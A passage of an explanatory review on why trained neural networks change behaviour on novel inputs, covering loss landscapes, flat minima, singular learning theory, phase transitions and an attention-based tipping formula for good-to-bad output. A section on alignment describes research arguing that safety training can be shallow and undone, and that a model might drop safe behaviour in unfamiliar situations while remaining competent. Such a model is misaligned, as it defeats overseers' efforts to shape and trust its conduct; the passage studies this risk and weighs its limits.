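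Medical images gave a similar result. The team trained ten copies of a network that detects eye disease in photographs of the retina, then tested them on a type of camera that was missing from the training data. The copies' AUCs varied more on the new camera than on the standard test set. The new camera's test set was smaller, with 287 images against 3,712, but the team estimated that chance would produce a difference this large less than 1% of the time. Two of the copies gave almost equally reliable probabilities on each of the four familiar cameras, but their reliability clearly differed on the new one.

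For language, the team trained 100 versions of a network that scores how similar two sentences are. On the standard test, the networks' scores correlated with human ratings at between 0.87 and 0.90. The team then checked whether each network rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and did the same for other professions. The correlation between these preferences and the real share of women in each profession ranged from about 0.3 to 0.7. The random seed strongly affected how much a network relied on this stereotype, but had little effect on its standard test score.

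D'Amour and colleagues distinguish failures caused by underspecification from those caused by a shortcut that improves accuracy on the training distribution and so is favoured by training. They cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. Fifty copies of that classifier might all rely on the ink and fail when it was absent. So although disagreement between copies can signal underspecification, agreement does not show that the copies are right.

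The chemists' own work also suggests that networks at different minima behave differently. *On the capacity and superposition of minima* examines underparameterised networks, which have too few weights to fit all the relevant information, and reports that different minima of the same landscape were good at different aspects of the problem. Training a second network to choose which minimum should classify each item raised the AUC by around 20% on a complex task.

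The two results come from opposite situations. A network with too few weights can't capture every pattern in its data, so its minima differ even on familiar inputs. Modern networks usually have more weights than they need, and their solutions can agree on nearly all familiar inputs but still differ on novel ones. The gain in AUC is good evidence that minima can complement one another, but not that combining them is safer on novel inputs. The network that selects between minima was also trained on familiar examples, so it could select the wrong one for a novel input.

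### New data changes the landscape

If some of the new inputs join the training set, they do enter the loss, and the landscape changes. Suppose that a landscape has two minima with these losses:

| | Loss on old data | Loss on new data |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.12 | 0.3 |

Training on old data alone makes A the better solution. If a share $s$ of the training examples is new, the average losses become

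$$E_A = 0.10(1-s) + 1.0s = 0.10 + 0.90s$$

$$E_B = 0.12(1-s) + 0.3s = 0.12 + 0.18s$$

The two are equal when $0.72s = 0.02$, which gives $s \approx 2.8\%$.

| Share of new data | Loss of A | Loss of B | Better minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.100 | 0.120 | A |
| 1% | 0.109 | 0.122 | A |
| 2.8% | 0.125 | 0.125 | Tie |
| 5% | 0.145 | 0.129 | B |
| 10% | 0.190 | 0.138 | B |

An engineer who retrains the system from scratch every month might get network A each time until the share of new data passes 2.8%, and network B after that. The two networks could differ in many ways besides their loss, so users might notice a sudden change after an update even though the data changed only slightly.

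By contrast, the average loss of a network frozen at A rises linearly, from 0.100 with no new data to 0.190 at 10%, with no jump at the 2.8% crossing point. The network's answer to any particular input never changes. The crossing point marks a change in which network training would favour, and nothing in the released network reflects it.

Even a retrained system may not switch at exactly that point. If the engineer continues training from A in small steps, a barrier can keep the network there long after B has become better. The example also treats A and B as fixed, but real minima move as the data changes, and some disappear.

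The crossing point depends mainly on how close the competition was to begin with. If A is better by $\delta$ on the old data and B is better by $g$ on the new data, they tie at

$$s = \frac{\delta}{\delta + g}$$

With the same $g$ of 0.7, a lead of 0.0002 instead of 0.02 would vanish once new data made up about 0.03% of the total. Several surveys of small networks found large numbers of minima with almost equal losses, so a little new data could change their ranking by loss. This would matter only if the minima behave differently, and a list of their training losses does not show whether they do.

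In *Evolution of K-means solution landscapes with the addition of dataset outliers* (2023), Dicks and Wales repeatedly mapped the landscape of K-means clustering as they added outliers to the data. K-means sorts data into a chosen number of clusters, $K$, each with a centre. The cost is the sum of the squared distances from the data points to their nearest centres, and the landscape's coordinates are the positions of the centres. K-means is not a neural network, but the study is a rare direct look at how outliers reshape a set of solutions.

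Suppose K-means has to form two clusters from ten points at 0 on a line and ten at 1. Putting each group in its own cluster gives zero error. Now add an outlier at position $x$, to the right of 1. If it joins the points at 1, the total squared error is $\frac{10}{11}(x-1)^2$. If it gets its own cluster, the other 20 points share a centre at 0.5, and the error is $20 \times 0.25 = 5$. The second arrangement has the lower error once $x$ exceeds about 3.35. Near that position, a very small movement of the outlier can change the best grouping of the other 20 points.

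Dicks and Wales added outliers one at a time to two datasets, four to measurements of 150 iris flowers and three to measurements of 214 pieces of glass. Both landscapes became more funnelled, with only small barriers between most minima and the best one. This should make the best solution easier to find, but routes through the funnel also grew longer, because the outliers could be grouped in more ways, and the remaining traps became harder to leave. When the iris data were grouped into six clusters, the average rate of escape from a selection of traps was about 90 times lower with four outliers than with none. Rates for individual traps rose and fell by much more than that as outliers were added, so the overall trend is more reliable than the exact factor.

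These findings are compatible because the team measured funnelling partly with the Shannon entropy, which depends on how widely the occupation spreads over the minima, not on the barriers between them. A search can therefore stay trapped for longer even when the landscape has fewer important traps.

The outliers also weakened the connection between low cost and accuracy. In the original glass data, lower-cost solutions generally matched the true types of glass better, but with three outliers, cost and accuracy were unrelated. The outliers had less effect on the iris data. With three clusters, the best solution added them to existing clusters and lost little accuracy. Dicks and Wales recommend keeping a varied set of low-cost solutions when a dataset contains several outliers, because the lowest-cost solution may not be the most accurate.

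The K-means result is only suggestive for neural networks. K-means squares distances, so a single remote point can shift the solution a lot, while a classifier's loss may respond less strongly to one odd example. Still, the study shows that a smoother landscape does not guarantee better answers when the data contains outliers.

### Are flat minima more robust?

Many researchers expect a network at a flat minimum to cope better with unseen data than one at a sharp minimum. Niroomand and colleagues give the usual argument. Slightly different data would move the minimum by some small displacement $p$. A network left at the old position would then have a loss above the new minimum of about

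$$\Delta E \approx \frac{1}{2}\,p^{\mathsf T} H p$$

where $H$ is the Hessian. In one dimension this is $\frac{1}{2}\mu p^2$, where $\mu$ is the curvature. For a displacement of 0.1, the loss rises by 0.005 if the curvature is 1 and by 0.5 if it is 100. They cite a training method that takes account of the landscape's shape and finds more robust solutions, meaning ones that do better on unseen test data.

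The argument assumes that the new data would move both minima by the same distance. If the new examples instead tilt the landscape by adding a slope of 0.1 everywhere, the minimum moves by $0.1/\mu$, which is 0.1 for the flat valley and 0.001 for the sharp one. A network that stays at the old minimum is then $0.1^2/2\mu$ above the new one, or 0.005 in the flat valley and 0.00005 in the sharp one. Flatness is now a disadvantage, because the same tilt moves the minimum further in a flat valley. Real data may shift, tilt and reshape a valley together, and we cannot tell from the old landscape how much of each to expect.

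Another connection between weights and inputs, which is easier to defend, is that a small change in the input acts like a small change in the first layer's weights. A unit in that layer multiplies each input value by a weight, so if the input is 3 and the weight is 2, raising either by 10% raises the product from 6 to 6.6. A network that tolerates one kind of change may therefore tolerate the other. But flatness is an average over all the training examples, so a network at a flat minimum can still be very sensitive on a few images. The connection also holds only near the training inputs, so it gives some reason to hope that a flat minimum will help with light fog, but almost no reason to expect it to help with a road sign the network has never seen.

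Laurent Dinh and colleagues raised a more basic objection in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize for Deep Nets* (2017). In a ReLU network, multiplying all the weights into a unit by 10 and dividing the weights out of it by 10 leaves the output exactly as it was. The curvature, however, can change enormously. Take a single unit with an incoming weight $a$ and an outgoing weight $b$, which should output 1 when its input is 1. The loss is $(1-ab)^2$, and wherever $ab = 1$ the Hessian has the eigenvalues

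$$0 \quad\text{and}\quad 2(a^2+b^2)$$

With $a = b = 1$, the larger eigenvalue is 4. With $a = 10$ and $b = 0.1$, it is about 200. The second setting is about 50 times as sharp as the first, but the two networks produce the same output for every input, including novel ones. Raw curvature therefore cannot determine how a network behaves on novel inputs.

Measuring changes to the weights as percentages avoids this problem in the example, since raising $a$ by 10% raises the output by 10% in both networks. Regularisation also helps, because the penalty on $a^2 + b^2$ is smallest when the two weights are equal, so rescaled copies no longer have the same loss. The chemists' surveys mostly use regularised networks of tanh units, which cannot be rescaled in this way. Dinh's objection therefore weakens simple comparisons between large ReLU networks more than it weakens those surveys.

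Some experimental evidence links flatness to smaller errors on unfamiliar inputs. Among networks that predict a small molecule's energy and the forces on its atoms, those with flatter training landscapes tended to make smaller errors at temperatures above those in the training data. The flatness measure used only training data and scaled each weight change to the size of the weights. However, a hotter molecule takes on more distorted versions of familiar shapes, which are less novel than a new chemical element.

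Making a network as flat as possible is not a sensible goal in itself. *When Flatter Is Not Always Better* (Munich Center for Machine Learning, 2026) describes experiments from a paper by Galli, Bartolomaeus and colleagues for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026. They designed training methods that take nearly the largest steps possible without making training unstable. These methods often led networks into the flattest regions available. Some networks arrived there very early and then almost stopped learning, with accuracy close to random guessing. The signals that adjust their hidden layers had become tiny.

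Other runs stayed near the flattest regions without reaching the extreme, and often achieved high test accuracy. When the team limited the largest steps, some of the failed runs succeeded. Extreme flatness can thus mean that a network has become insensitive to its weights because it has learned very little. The experiments concern learning and ordinary test accuracy, so they do not settle whether moderately flat minima are safer on novel inputs.

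### Missing chemical elements

One way to overcome the limits of a landscape calculated only from training data is to calculate a second one from unfamiliar data and compare the two. Dale, Li and colleagues did this in *Evaluating the limits of the physics learned by a machine learning model* for networks that predict the properties of materials. They trained each network on a database that left out one or more chemical elements, then altered the trained weights by varying amounts and compared how the loss changed on familiar materials and on materials containing the missing elements.

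The researchers suggest that a jump in the loss may mark a place where a network fails to generalise, and that the size of the weight change needed to reach one could measure how robust the network's learned features are. The networks in this work did not generalise to the missing elements, and the researchers could not explain why.

A companion poster, *Probing Feature Representations in ML Models for Materials Discovery Through Loss*, has more mixed results. Networks that predicted enthalpy, a measure of a material's energy, usually did well on chemistry missing from their training data, unless that data lacked oxides. Networks that predicted the band gap, which affects how well a material conducts electricity, did badly on materials containing iron or oxygen if that element had been missing from training. An omission that is harmless for one task can therefore be serious for another, so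 counting unfamiliar elements would not be enough to predict a failure.

This comparison comes closer to the question of novel inputs than a survey of training minima does, but it requires the right answers for the unfamiliar cases, which developers usually lack. Anyone who has those answers can measure the network's error directly. The landscape would add most if its shape explained the error or predicted failures on untested elements. Dale and colleagues present the link between jumps and failures as a possibility.

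### Simple and complex solutions

Statisticians have their own account of how one group of solutions gives way to another. It comes from singular learning theory, which the Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed for models, including neural networks, in which many weight settings can represent the same function. The theory usually assumes Bayesian learning. Instead of training one network, a Bayesian assigns a probability to every weight setting and updates it as data arrives. After $n$ examples, the probability of a setting $w$ is proportional to

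$$\varphi(w)\,e^{-nL(w)}$$

where $\varphi(w)$ is its probability before any data and $L(w)$ is its average loss. Apart from $\varphi$, this is the Boltzmann distribution that chemists use, with $1/n$ in place of the temperature. Collecting more data is like cooling the system.

To compare two regions of weight space, one adds up this quantity over each region and takes the negative logarithm, which gives the free energy. The region with the lower free energy has the higher probability. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, explain that for large $n$ the free energy of the region around a minimum is approximately

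$$F_n \approx nL + c\log n$$

where $c$ is the local learning coefficient, a measure of the solution's complexity. It describes how quickly the set of nearly optimal weights shrinks as one demands a lower loss. With a single weight $w$ and a loss of $w^2$, the weights with a loss below 0.0001 lie within 0.01 of the minimum, and $c$ is 1/2. With a loss of $w^4$, they lie within 0.1 of it, and $c$ is 1/4. The broader basin has the lower coefficient and counts as simpler.

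The harmonic approximation in the chemists' method treats every basin as quadratic, like $w^2$. It would therefore give all minima with the same number of weights the same value of $c$, and differences in width would only add a constant to the free energy. Singular learning theory is designed for flat directions, where this approximation fails.

The two terms in the formula grow at different speeds. The loss term is proportional to $n$, while the complexity term grows only with its logarithm. With little data, a simple solution can be more probable despite its higher loss, and with enough data the more accurate one overtakes it. Suppose that A, from the earlier example, has a loss of 0.10 and a coefficient of 30, while B has a loss of 0.12 and a coefficient of 20. Using only old data:

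| Examples, $n$ | Free energy of A | Free energy of B | More probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 307 | 258 | B |
| 4,170 | 667 | 667 | Tie |
| 10,000 | 1,276 | 1,384 | A |

A tenfold preference for B becomes a tenfold preference for A over about 260 examples, a small fraction of the 4,170 needed to reach the tie. Smaller terms that the formula leaves out would move the exact point of the switch. The switch happens even though every example comes from the same distribution. More data of the old kind favours A, while new data favoured B in the earlier calculation, so both the amount of data and its mixture can change which solution is preferred.

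Ordinary training produces one network by gradual steps, so it need not follow these probabilities. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues point to 2025 experiments by Carroll and others in which training and the probabilities seem to agree. Carroll and others trained transformers to infer a linear relationship from examples in the input. The networks first moved towards a solution that worked for relationships in general, and later settled on one that had memorised the relationships seen in training. The general solution had a lower estimated coefficient, so the networks went from simple to complex during training, as the theory predicts for growing amounts of data.

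In that experiment, the simpler solution was better suited to unfamiliar problems. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues worry about the opposite case in AI alignment, the problem of making sure that an AI system tries to do what people want. Most alignment methods shape a model's behaviour through its training data, for example by adding examples of good answers or rewarding answers that people prefer. Developers hope that the desired behaviour will fit this data best.

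Even if it does, they argue, training might produce something else. Human values involve many exceptions and fine distinctions, and a rough rule that fits most of the training examples may be much simpler. With limited data, the rough rule could be the more probable solution despite its slightly higher loss. The two solutions might behave alike in tests on familiar inputs and differ only in new situations, as "get the coin" and "go right" did in CoinRun. Compressing a model to run on a phone or a robot could make the rough rule more likely, since compression gives up some accuracy for simplicity.

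They add that safety training may change a model less deeply than its original training did. Other researchers have found that a little further training can undo the effects of safety training. If the structures behind safe behaviour are more fragile than those behind general competence, a model in an unfamiliar situation could stop behaving safely while remaining competent.

The formula supports only part of this argument. It shows that a worse-fitting solution can be more probable when data is limited, but not that the simpler solution will be the dangerous one. In Carroll's experiment, the simpler solution generalised better. The values of $c$ for "aligned" and "misaligned" versions of a large language model are also unknown, so nobody can calculate how much data would be enough, and the argument includes no estimate of how likely alignment training is to fail in this way.

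Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues answer two objections to their programme. The first is that trial and error will be enough, since machine learning has come this far with little theory. They reply that engineers also built steam engines by trial and error, but needed thermodynamics to make them safe at extreme pressures and temperatures. The second is that the link between data and behaviour is too complicated to understand, so effort is better spent on safeguards around released systems. The team considers some progress likely but accepts that the level of understanding needed for safety may not be achievable.

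### An experiment that nobody seems to have done

No published study appears to apply the chemists' full method of listing minima, transition states and barriers directly to sudden shifts on out-of-distribution inputs. Several studies have done part of this. Chitturi's team tested every minimum they found, but on familiar, correctly labelled data. D'Amour's team tested many networks on unfamiliar images but did not map the landscape between the networks. Dale's team compared landscapes for familiar and unfamiliar materials, but only near trained networks.

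Researchers could combine these approaches on a small network. The three-atom cluster would suit this well because simulation can give the right answer for any starting position. Researchers could train on starting positions from a small cube, list the minima, and test each one on positions increasingly far outside the cube. They could then check whether minima in the same funnel, or with low barriers between them, fail at similar distances. To be useful, the landscape would have to predict those failures better than training loss and ordinary test accuracy do.

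A positive result would help developers choose between trained networks before release. It would not show where a particular frozen network changes its answer, because that boundary lies in input space. The chemists' search algorithms could in principle also run in input space, since the gap between two logits is a smooth function of the input if the network uses tanh units. Someone could fix the weights, treat that gap as a height, and look for the lowest pass between two images. That route might well run through patterns that no camera would record, so the search would also need a way to stay among realistic inputs.

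## Physics models of sudden changes in a fixed network's output

Besides studying landscapes over weights, physicists have built models in which the weights stay fixed and the input, context or a setting changes. For one old type of network, the comparison with energy is exact.

### Hopfield networks

In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield described a network that works as a memory. Each of its $N$ units is either +1 or −1, and any two units influence each other equally. A memory is one particular pattern of +1s and −1s. Storing a set of memories determines the strengths of the connections, which then stay fixed. Thériault and Tantari (2024), in *Dense Hopfield networks in the teacher-student setting*, give the energy of a state as

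$$H = -N\left(m_1^2 + m_2^2 + \dots + m_M^2\right)$$

where $M$ is the number of memories and $m_1$ is the state's overlap with memory 1, $m_2$ its overlap with memory 2, and so on. An overlap is the number of units that agree with the memory minus the number that disagree, divided by $N$. It is 1 for a perfect copy of the memory and close to 0 for a random pattern, so the energy is low when the state closely resembles a memory.

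To recall something, a program sets the units to an input and then updates them one at a time, giving each the value that lowers the energy. It stops at a minimum, where no single change would lower the energy further. Suppose a network of 100 units stores two memories that agree on 50 units and differ on the other 50. An input has the shared units right, and some of the remaining 50 match memory 1 while the rest match memory 2:

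| Units matching memory 1, out of 50 | Overlap with memory 1 | Overlap with memory 2 | Energy at the start | Memory recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.00 | 0.00 | −100 | 1 |
| 35 | 0.70 | 0.30 | −58 | 1 |
| 26 | 0.52 | 0.48 | −50.08 | 1 |
| 24 | 0.48 | 0.52 | −50.08 | 2 |
| 0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | −100 | 2 |

A difference of two units out of 100 determines whether the network recalls memory 1 or memory 2. When exactly 25 units match each memory, the energy is −50, which is the top of the ridge between the two basins. The result then depends on which unit the program updates first.

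These basins lie in the space of the network's own states. Because the input is the starting state, the basin boundaries also divide the inputs. An image classifier has decision boundaries between inputs too, but a signal passes through its layers only once. The signal does not descend an energy landscape, and the classifier's answers are not energy minima. An energy landscape can therefore fully explain a sudden change in a Hopfield network's output, but it is only an analogy for most modern networks.

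Given an input that resembles none of its memories, the network still settles at some energy minimum, much as softmax still divides all its probability among the known classes. Overloading the network has a similar effect, because it can store only about 0.14 random memories per unit, or 140 with 1,000 units, before it stops recalling them accurately. Thériault and Tantari study a generalisation in which units interact in groups of $p$ instead of in pairs. This raises the capacity to roughly $N^{p-1}$ memories for $N$ units. Under some conditions, such a network recalls a memory only if it starts close to that memory. Under others, it settles into patterns that mix all the memories without matching any.

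### When a steep curve is a phase transition

Physicists describe changes like these with an order parameter and a control parameter. An order parameter is a measured number that is near zero in one regime and large in another, and a control parameter is a quantity that researchers vary. For a Hopfield network, the overlap can serve as the order parameter and random noise as the control parameter.

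Take a network with a single memory, and let each unit sometimes move to the higher-energy value, as atoms do when they are warm. If the strength $T$ of this noise plays the part of temperature, an infinitely large network has an overlap of exactly zero above $T = 2$ and a positive overlap below it. The typical overlaps for networks of ordinary size, ignoring the sign, are:

| Noise, $T$ | 100 units | 10,000 units |
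|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.014 |

The curve is rounded in the small network, where some overlap remains by chance above the transition, and much closer to a sharp corner in the large one. This sharpening with size is the usual test of a phase transition, because a finite system can only approach the true discontinuity. The curve sharpens because each unit that matches the memory makes the others more likely to match it.

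A steep curve can have causes other than a phase transition. In the earlier fog example, the probability of answer A fell faster when the logits had a steeper slope, which was set by one number in a formula. To tell a rounded phase transition from a slope that is just steep, researchers would have to repeat the measurement on larger systems, because measuring one network more carefully could never distinguish them.

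All-or-nothing scores can also make smooth improvement look abrupt. If an answer has ten tokens and all of them must be right, raising the accuracy per token from 80% to 95% raises the score from 11% to 60%. Hong and Hong (2025) summarise this criticism, made by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*. Their paper studies training, but the criticism also applies to a fixed network's output. They also cite an earlier review's caution that deep learning is far from thermal equilibrium, so "phase transition" is often a metaphor.

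### Image classifiers under growing noise

Seidler and Abel (2025), in *Transition of AI Models in dependence of noise*, ran a test similar to the physicists' on trained image classifiers. They kept the weights fixed and made the images noisier, so the study concerns degraded input. They started with eight models from the EfficientNet family, with between 5.3 million and 66 million weights, all trained on ImageNet photographs.

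The noise came from a recipe used to train image generators. Over up to 5,000 steps, it fades the image and adds random noise in its place. In the standard form of the recipe, the image after $t$ steps is

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon$$

where $x_0$ is the original, $\varepsilon$ is random noise, and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from 1 towards 0.

Accuracy fell to near zero between about 1,000 and 2,000 steps for all eight networks. The larger networks were more accurate, and their accuracy fell more sharply. The curves shared a threshold, which Seidler and Abel give as step 1,845.934 in one place and about 2,000 in another.

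Eight networks covering only about a factor of 12 in size are too few to establish a trend, so the team also trained much smaller versions from scratch on the CIFAR-100 photographs. These ranged over about three powers of ten in size, starting at 10,000 weights. For each network, the team measured how much extra noise it took for accuracy to fall from a high level to a low one, such as from 0.9 to 0.1. They plotted the logarithm of this width against the logarithm of the number of weights and fitted a straight line. Its slope corresponds to

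$$\text{width} \propto N^{-0.27}$$

where $N$ is now the number of weights. A network with ten times as many weights therefore has a transition about 1.9 times narrower, and one with a thousand times as many has a transition about 6.5 times narrower. The fit describes only these widths, as the team did not fit a formula to the accuracy curves themselves.

This is the best evidence here that a fixed network's response to degraded input can sharpen as the network grows. In the example of the thousand foggy photographs, the images seem to lose their correct labels at more similar fog levels when the network is larger. A large classifier's average accuracy might then collapse with less gradual warning than a small one's.

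The measurements may not be reliable, though. A network with 10,000 weights does very badly on CIFAR-100 even without noise, and the paper does not make clear how a level such as 0.9 applies to a network that never reaches it. The paper also lists two test sets for the large networks: all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and a ten-class subset called Imagenette.

The shared threshold may also reflect the images more than the networks. At step 1,000, the recipe has multiplied the original image by about 0.35, and by step 1,846, by about 0.03. Seidler and Abel remark that no information is left for the network to use in this range. If so, every classifier would have to fail by about that point, however it works internally. They hoped to find that similar networks share the same scaling law, but did not have enough computing power to test other families. Fog, glare and dirt differ from this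 kind of noise, which changes every pixel independently.

### Changing a number in a prompt

Choosing what to measure is harder for a language model, because its output is one of a vast number of possible texts. In *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2024) compare whole probability distributions over outputs and look for places where the distribution changes quickly, so they don't need to choose an order parameter in advance.

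They vary a number $T$ in the prompt, in equal steps. At each point between two values, they average the model's output distribution over the $L$ values to the left and the $L$ values to the right. Then they calculate how well an ideal judge could tell from a single output which side it came from. Their preferred measure works out as

$$D = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x \frac{\left(P_{\text{left}}(x)-P_{\text{right}}(x)\right)^2}{P_{\text{left}}(x)+P_{\text{right}}(x)}$$

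where $x$ runs over the possible outputs. It is 0 if the two distributions are the same and 1 if they have no output in common. A peak in $D$ marks an abrupt change.

Imagine a model that only ever answers "True" or "False", and that answers "True" 10% of the time when $T$ is 42 or less and 90% of the time when it is larger. With $L = 3$, the method gives:

| Dividing point | $D$ |
|---|---|
| 42.5 | 0.64 |
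| 43.5 | 0.31 |
| 44.5 | 0.10 |
| 45.5 | 0 |

The peak is in the right place, but it spans several numbers even though the model changes its behaviour between two neighbouring ones. The width of a peak therefore depends partly on the chosen $L$.

Arnold and colleagues tested the prompt "T is larger than 42. True or False?", replacing T with different whole numbers and sampling 10,280 ten-token outputs for each. Mistral-7B-Instruct, which is trained to follow instructions, and a chat-tuned version of Llama 3 both had a clear peak at about 42. The underlying models without this extra training had no peak, and neither did any of the Pythia models, a family released for research. The team takes this as a sign that the untuned models cannot order whole numbers, but those models might just be bad at answering questions in this format.

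A good answer has to change suddenly at 42, so a peak shows only that the behaviour changes. Someone still has to judge whether it should change there.

When the prompt was just a number, the output of all the Pythia models changed abruptly between 2020 and 2021. The probable cause is the tokeniser, the separate software that divides text into tokens before the network receives it. It turns numbers in a range below 2021 into one token each, and numbers in a range from 2021 upwards into two, so the network receives a different sequence when the number rises by one. Models with other tokenising rules did not have this abrupt change. The Mistral models and the untuned Llama had a smaller one at 2023 or 2024, perhaps because their training data ended around then and the content was unfamiliar, although the team did not test this explanation.

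They define a phase transition more loosely than physicists do, counting any sudden shift in a system's qualitative behaviour as a control parameter varies. They did not check whether the peaks sharpen in larger systems. The method can find changes that nobody thought to look for, but someone has to choose the prompt and the quantity to vary. It also needs the model's token probabilities, or a separate trained classifier to estimate the differences.

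### Turning up the temperature

The same method can be applied while varying a setting instead of the input. Language models usually have a temperature setting $T$, which divides every logit before the softmax. A low temperature makes the most likely token almost certain to be chosen, and a high one makes the choice nearly random. For a small Pythia model and one prompt, Arnold and colleagues found peaks at temperatures of about 0.02 and 0.5. The model produced a single continuation below the lower peak, sensible text between the peaks, and random text above the higher one.

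They also calculated a heat capacity, using the negative logarithm of a text's probability at $T = 1$ as its energy. This heat capacity peaked and dipped close to the same temperatures. It describes the possible outputs of a single fixed network, unlike chemists' heat capacities for neural networks, which describe a collection of possible weights. Unlike a heat capacity in ordinary thermal equilibrium, it can be negative, because the model samples tokens one at a time instead of comparing whole texts.

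The peak near 0.5 is probably not a phase transition. The team saw a similar peak in a crude model that draws words by their overall frequency, regardless of neighbouring words. They suggest calling it a crossover, a gradual change from one regime to another. A peak found by this method therefore need not involve collective behaviour.

Nakaishi, Nishikawa and Hukushima (2024), in *Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages*, have stronger evidence because they varied the size of the system, which in their case is the length of the text. They generated texts with a Pythia model of 160 million weights, replaced each word with its part of speech, and measured

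$$\tau = N \times (\text{variance of the share of proper nouns between texts})$$

where $N$ is the length of the text. If distant words have little to do with each other, the variance shrinks in proportion to $1/N$ and $\tau$ levels off. If each text gets stuck in a pattern of its own, the variance stays the same and $\tau$ keeps growing with $N$.

$\tau$ grew in proportion to text length at temperatures below about 1 and levelled off at higher temperatures. Near this temperature, correlations decayed as a power of distance, as they do in human writing. Low-temperature texts were repetitive, and the number of distinct repeating periods also grew with length. Larger models and models of other languages behaved similarly. The transition appeared only after roughly 100 training steps.

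This transition occurs in a network with fixed weights, and it passes the size test. But the operator sets the control parameter, which is a sampling setting, so an unfamiliar prompt does not move the model across the transition.

### A tipping formula for one attention head

Neil Johnson and Frank Yingjie Huo, physicists at George Washington University, have tried to predict when a language model will switch from good content to bad within a response. *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior*, their paper whose first version appeared in April 2025, presents a theory that starts from a single attention head, the part of a transformer that combines information from different tokens.

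A transformer represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers that can be pictured as an arrow. The dot product of two vectors is large if both are long and point in similar directions. A simplified attention head takes the dot product of the latest token's vector with the vector of every token so far, turns the results into weights with softmax, and uses those weights to average the vectors. The next token is the one whose vector has the largest dot product with this average.

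Let A be the prompt, B good content and D bad content. Suppose the head starts by producing B, and has now produced it $n$ times. Ignoring a constant factor, the average is

$$c = e^{A \cdot B} A + n\,e^{B \cdot B} B$$

The output changes to D when $c \cdot D$ exceeds $c \cdot B$. Solving for $n$ gives the number of Bs before the change:

$$n^* = \frac{A \cdot (B-D)}{B \cdot (D-B)}\; e^{A \cdot B - B \cdot B}$$

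rounded up to the next whole number. The prompt favours B over D, which keeps the output good. Every new B takes attention away from the prompt, and if B itself favours D, the prompt's influence eventually becomes too weak to prevent the change.

Johnson and Huo (2025), in *Multispin Physics of AI Tipping Points and Hallucinations*, give an example with $A = (0.383, -0.321, 0)$, $B = (0.820, 0, 0)$ and $D = (0.866, 0.500, 0)$. The formula gives 2.65, which rounds up to 3. With these vectors, D wins once the prompt's share of the attention falls below about 21%:

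| Bs so far | Share of attention on the prompt | Next output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | B |
| 1 | 41% | B |
| 2 | 26% | B |
| 3 | 19% | D |

The output is therefore B, B, B, D, and it stays at D. It switches abruptly even though the attention changes gradually, as in any system that outputs only the highest-scoring option.

There are three possibilities:

| Condition | What happens |
|---|---|
| $A \cdot D > A \cdot B$ | D from the start, $n^* = 0$ |
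| $A \cdot B > A \cdot D$ and $B \cdot D > B \cdot B$ | B first, then D after $n^*$ steps |
| $A \cdot B > A \cdot D$ and $B \cdot D < B \cdot B$ | B for ever, no tipping |

The output can tip from B to D after a delay only if $B \cdot D$ exceeds $B \cdot B$, which requires D to be a longer vector than B. Delayed tipping in this theory therefore depends on the lengths of the vectors as well as their directions, and it could not happen if all the vectors had the same length.

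Other content in the prompt adds its own terms to the numerator. In an example from *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (Johnson and Huo, 2026), adding content that leans towards D gives $n^* = 1$, while adding content that points in exactly the opposite direction gives $n^* = 4$. The April 2025 paper also argues that saying "please" to a chatbot makes no difference, because polite words probably point in directions unrelated to either B or D, so their terms are close to zero. The argument holds only if that assumption about the vectors is correct.

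### From one head to a whole model

The formula follows algebraically from the definition of the simplified head, so it must match a simulation of that head. A match is a check on the arithmetic, not evidence about language models. The head has no information about word order, and Johnson and Huo leave out the trained matrices that real heads apply before comparing tokens. Real models also have many heads in each layer, many layers, and other processing in between.

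The 2025 papers only sketch the step from one head to a full model. Johnson and Huo expected the likelihood of tipping in a many-layered model to be "very crudely similar" to that in a single head. Huo and Johnson (2026), in *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs*, themselves write of the one-head picture's "massive over-simplifications" and derive a version for any number of layers. In this version, the output changes when the fraction of the original prompt that survives in the final state falls to

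$$\frac{B \cdot (D-B)}{(A-B) \cdot (B-D)}$$

With the vectors above, this gives the same 21% as before. The calculation now includes the skip connections that copy each layer's input to its output, but it still uses one simplified head per layer and leaves out the trained matrices. The original formula also approximates this calculation for one layer without a skip connection.

Huo and Johnson support the emphasis on attention with experiments on GPT-2, a language model from 2019. When they removed the other processing steps, the model still suddenly began repeating itself, though at a different point and with different words. Using 360 prompts, they also stopped tokens from exchanging information in one layer at a time. This disrupted the output most in layers whose attention was widely spread, often reducing it to a single repeated token. These experiments show that attention can produce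 sudden repetition, but they do not explain harmful answers.

Applying the formula to a real model also requires vectors for "good" and "bad". Johnson and Huo write six phrases of each kind for every topic. For the question "Is the Earth flat?", the good vector, B, comes from phrases such as "The Earth is round", and the bad vector, D, from phrases such as "The Earth is flat". They run each phrase through the model, average its vectors in the second-to-last layer, and then average the results over the six phrases of each kind.

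They use a late layer because the method gives wrong predictions with vectors from the first. Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior*, looked inside Pythia-12B, a model with 12 billion weights, while it processed the flat-Earth question. They followed the quantity

$$x = C \cdot (D-B)$$

where $C$ is the average vector of the conversation so far. In the first few layers $x$ slightly favoured B. It then changed sign and grew to 405 times its early size in favour of D. For "What is the capital of France?" it grew only 25-fold.

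Almost the entire network has therefore run before the formula is applied, so the formula summarises a preference formed in the earlier layers without explaining why it formed. The results also depend on the choice of phrases. When the researchers resampled their six phrases, the 95% intervals for the difference between $A \cdot D$ and $A \cdot B$ included zero for many combinations of model and prompt. In those cases, the phrases did not firmly establish even whether the prompt favoured B or D.

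### The tests on six models

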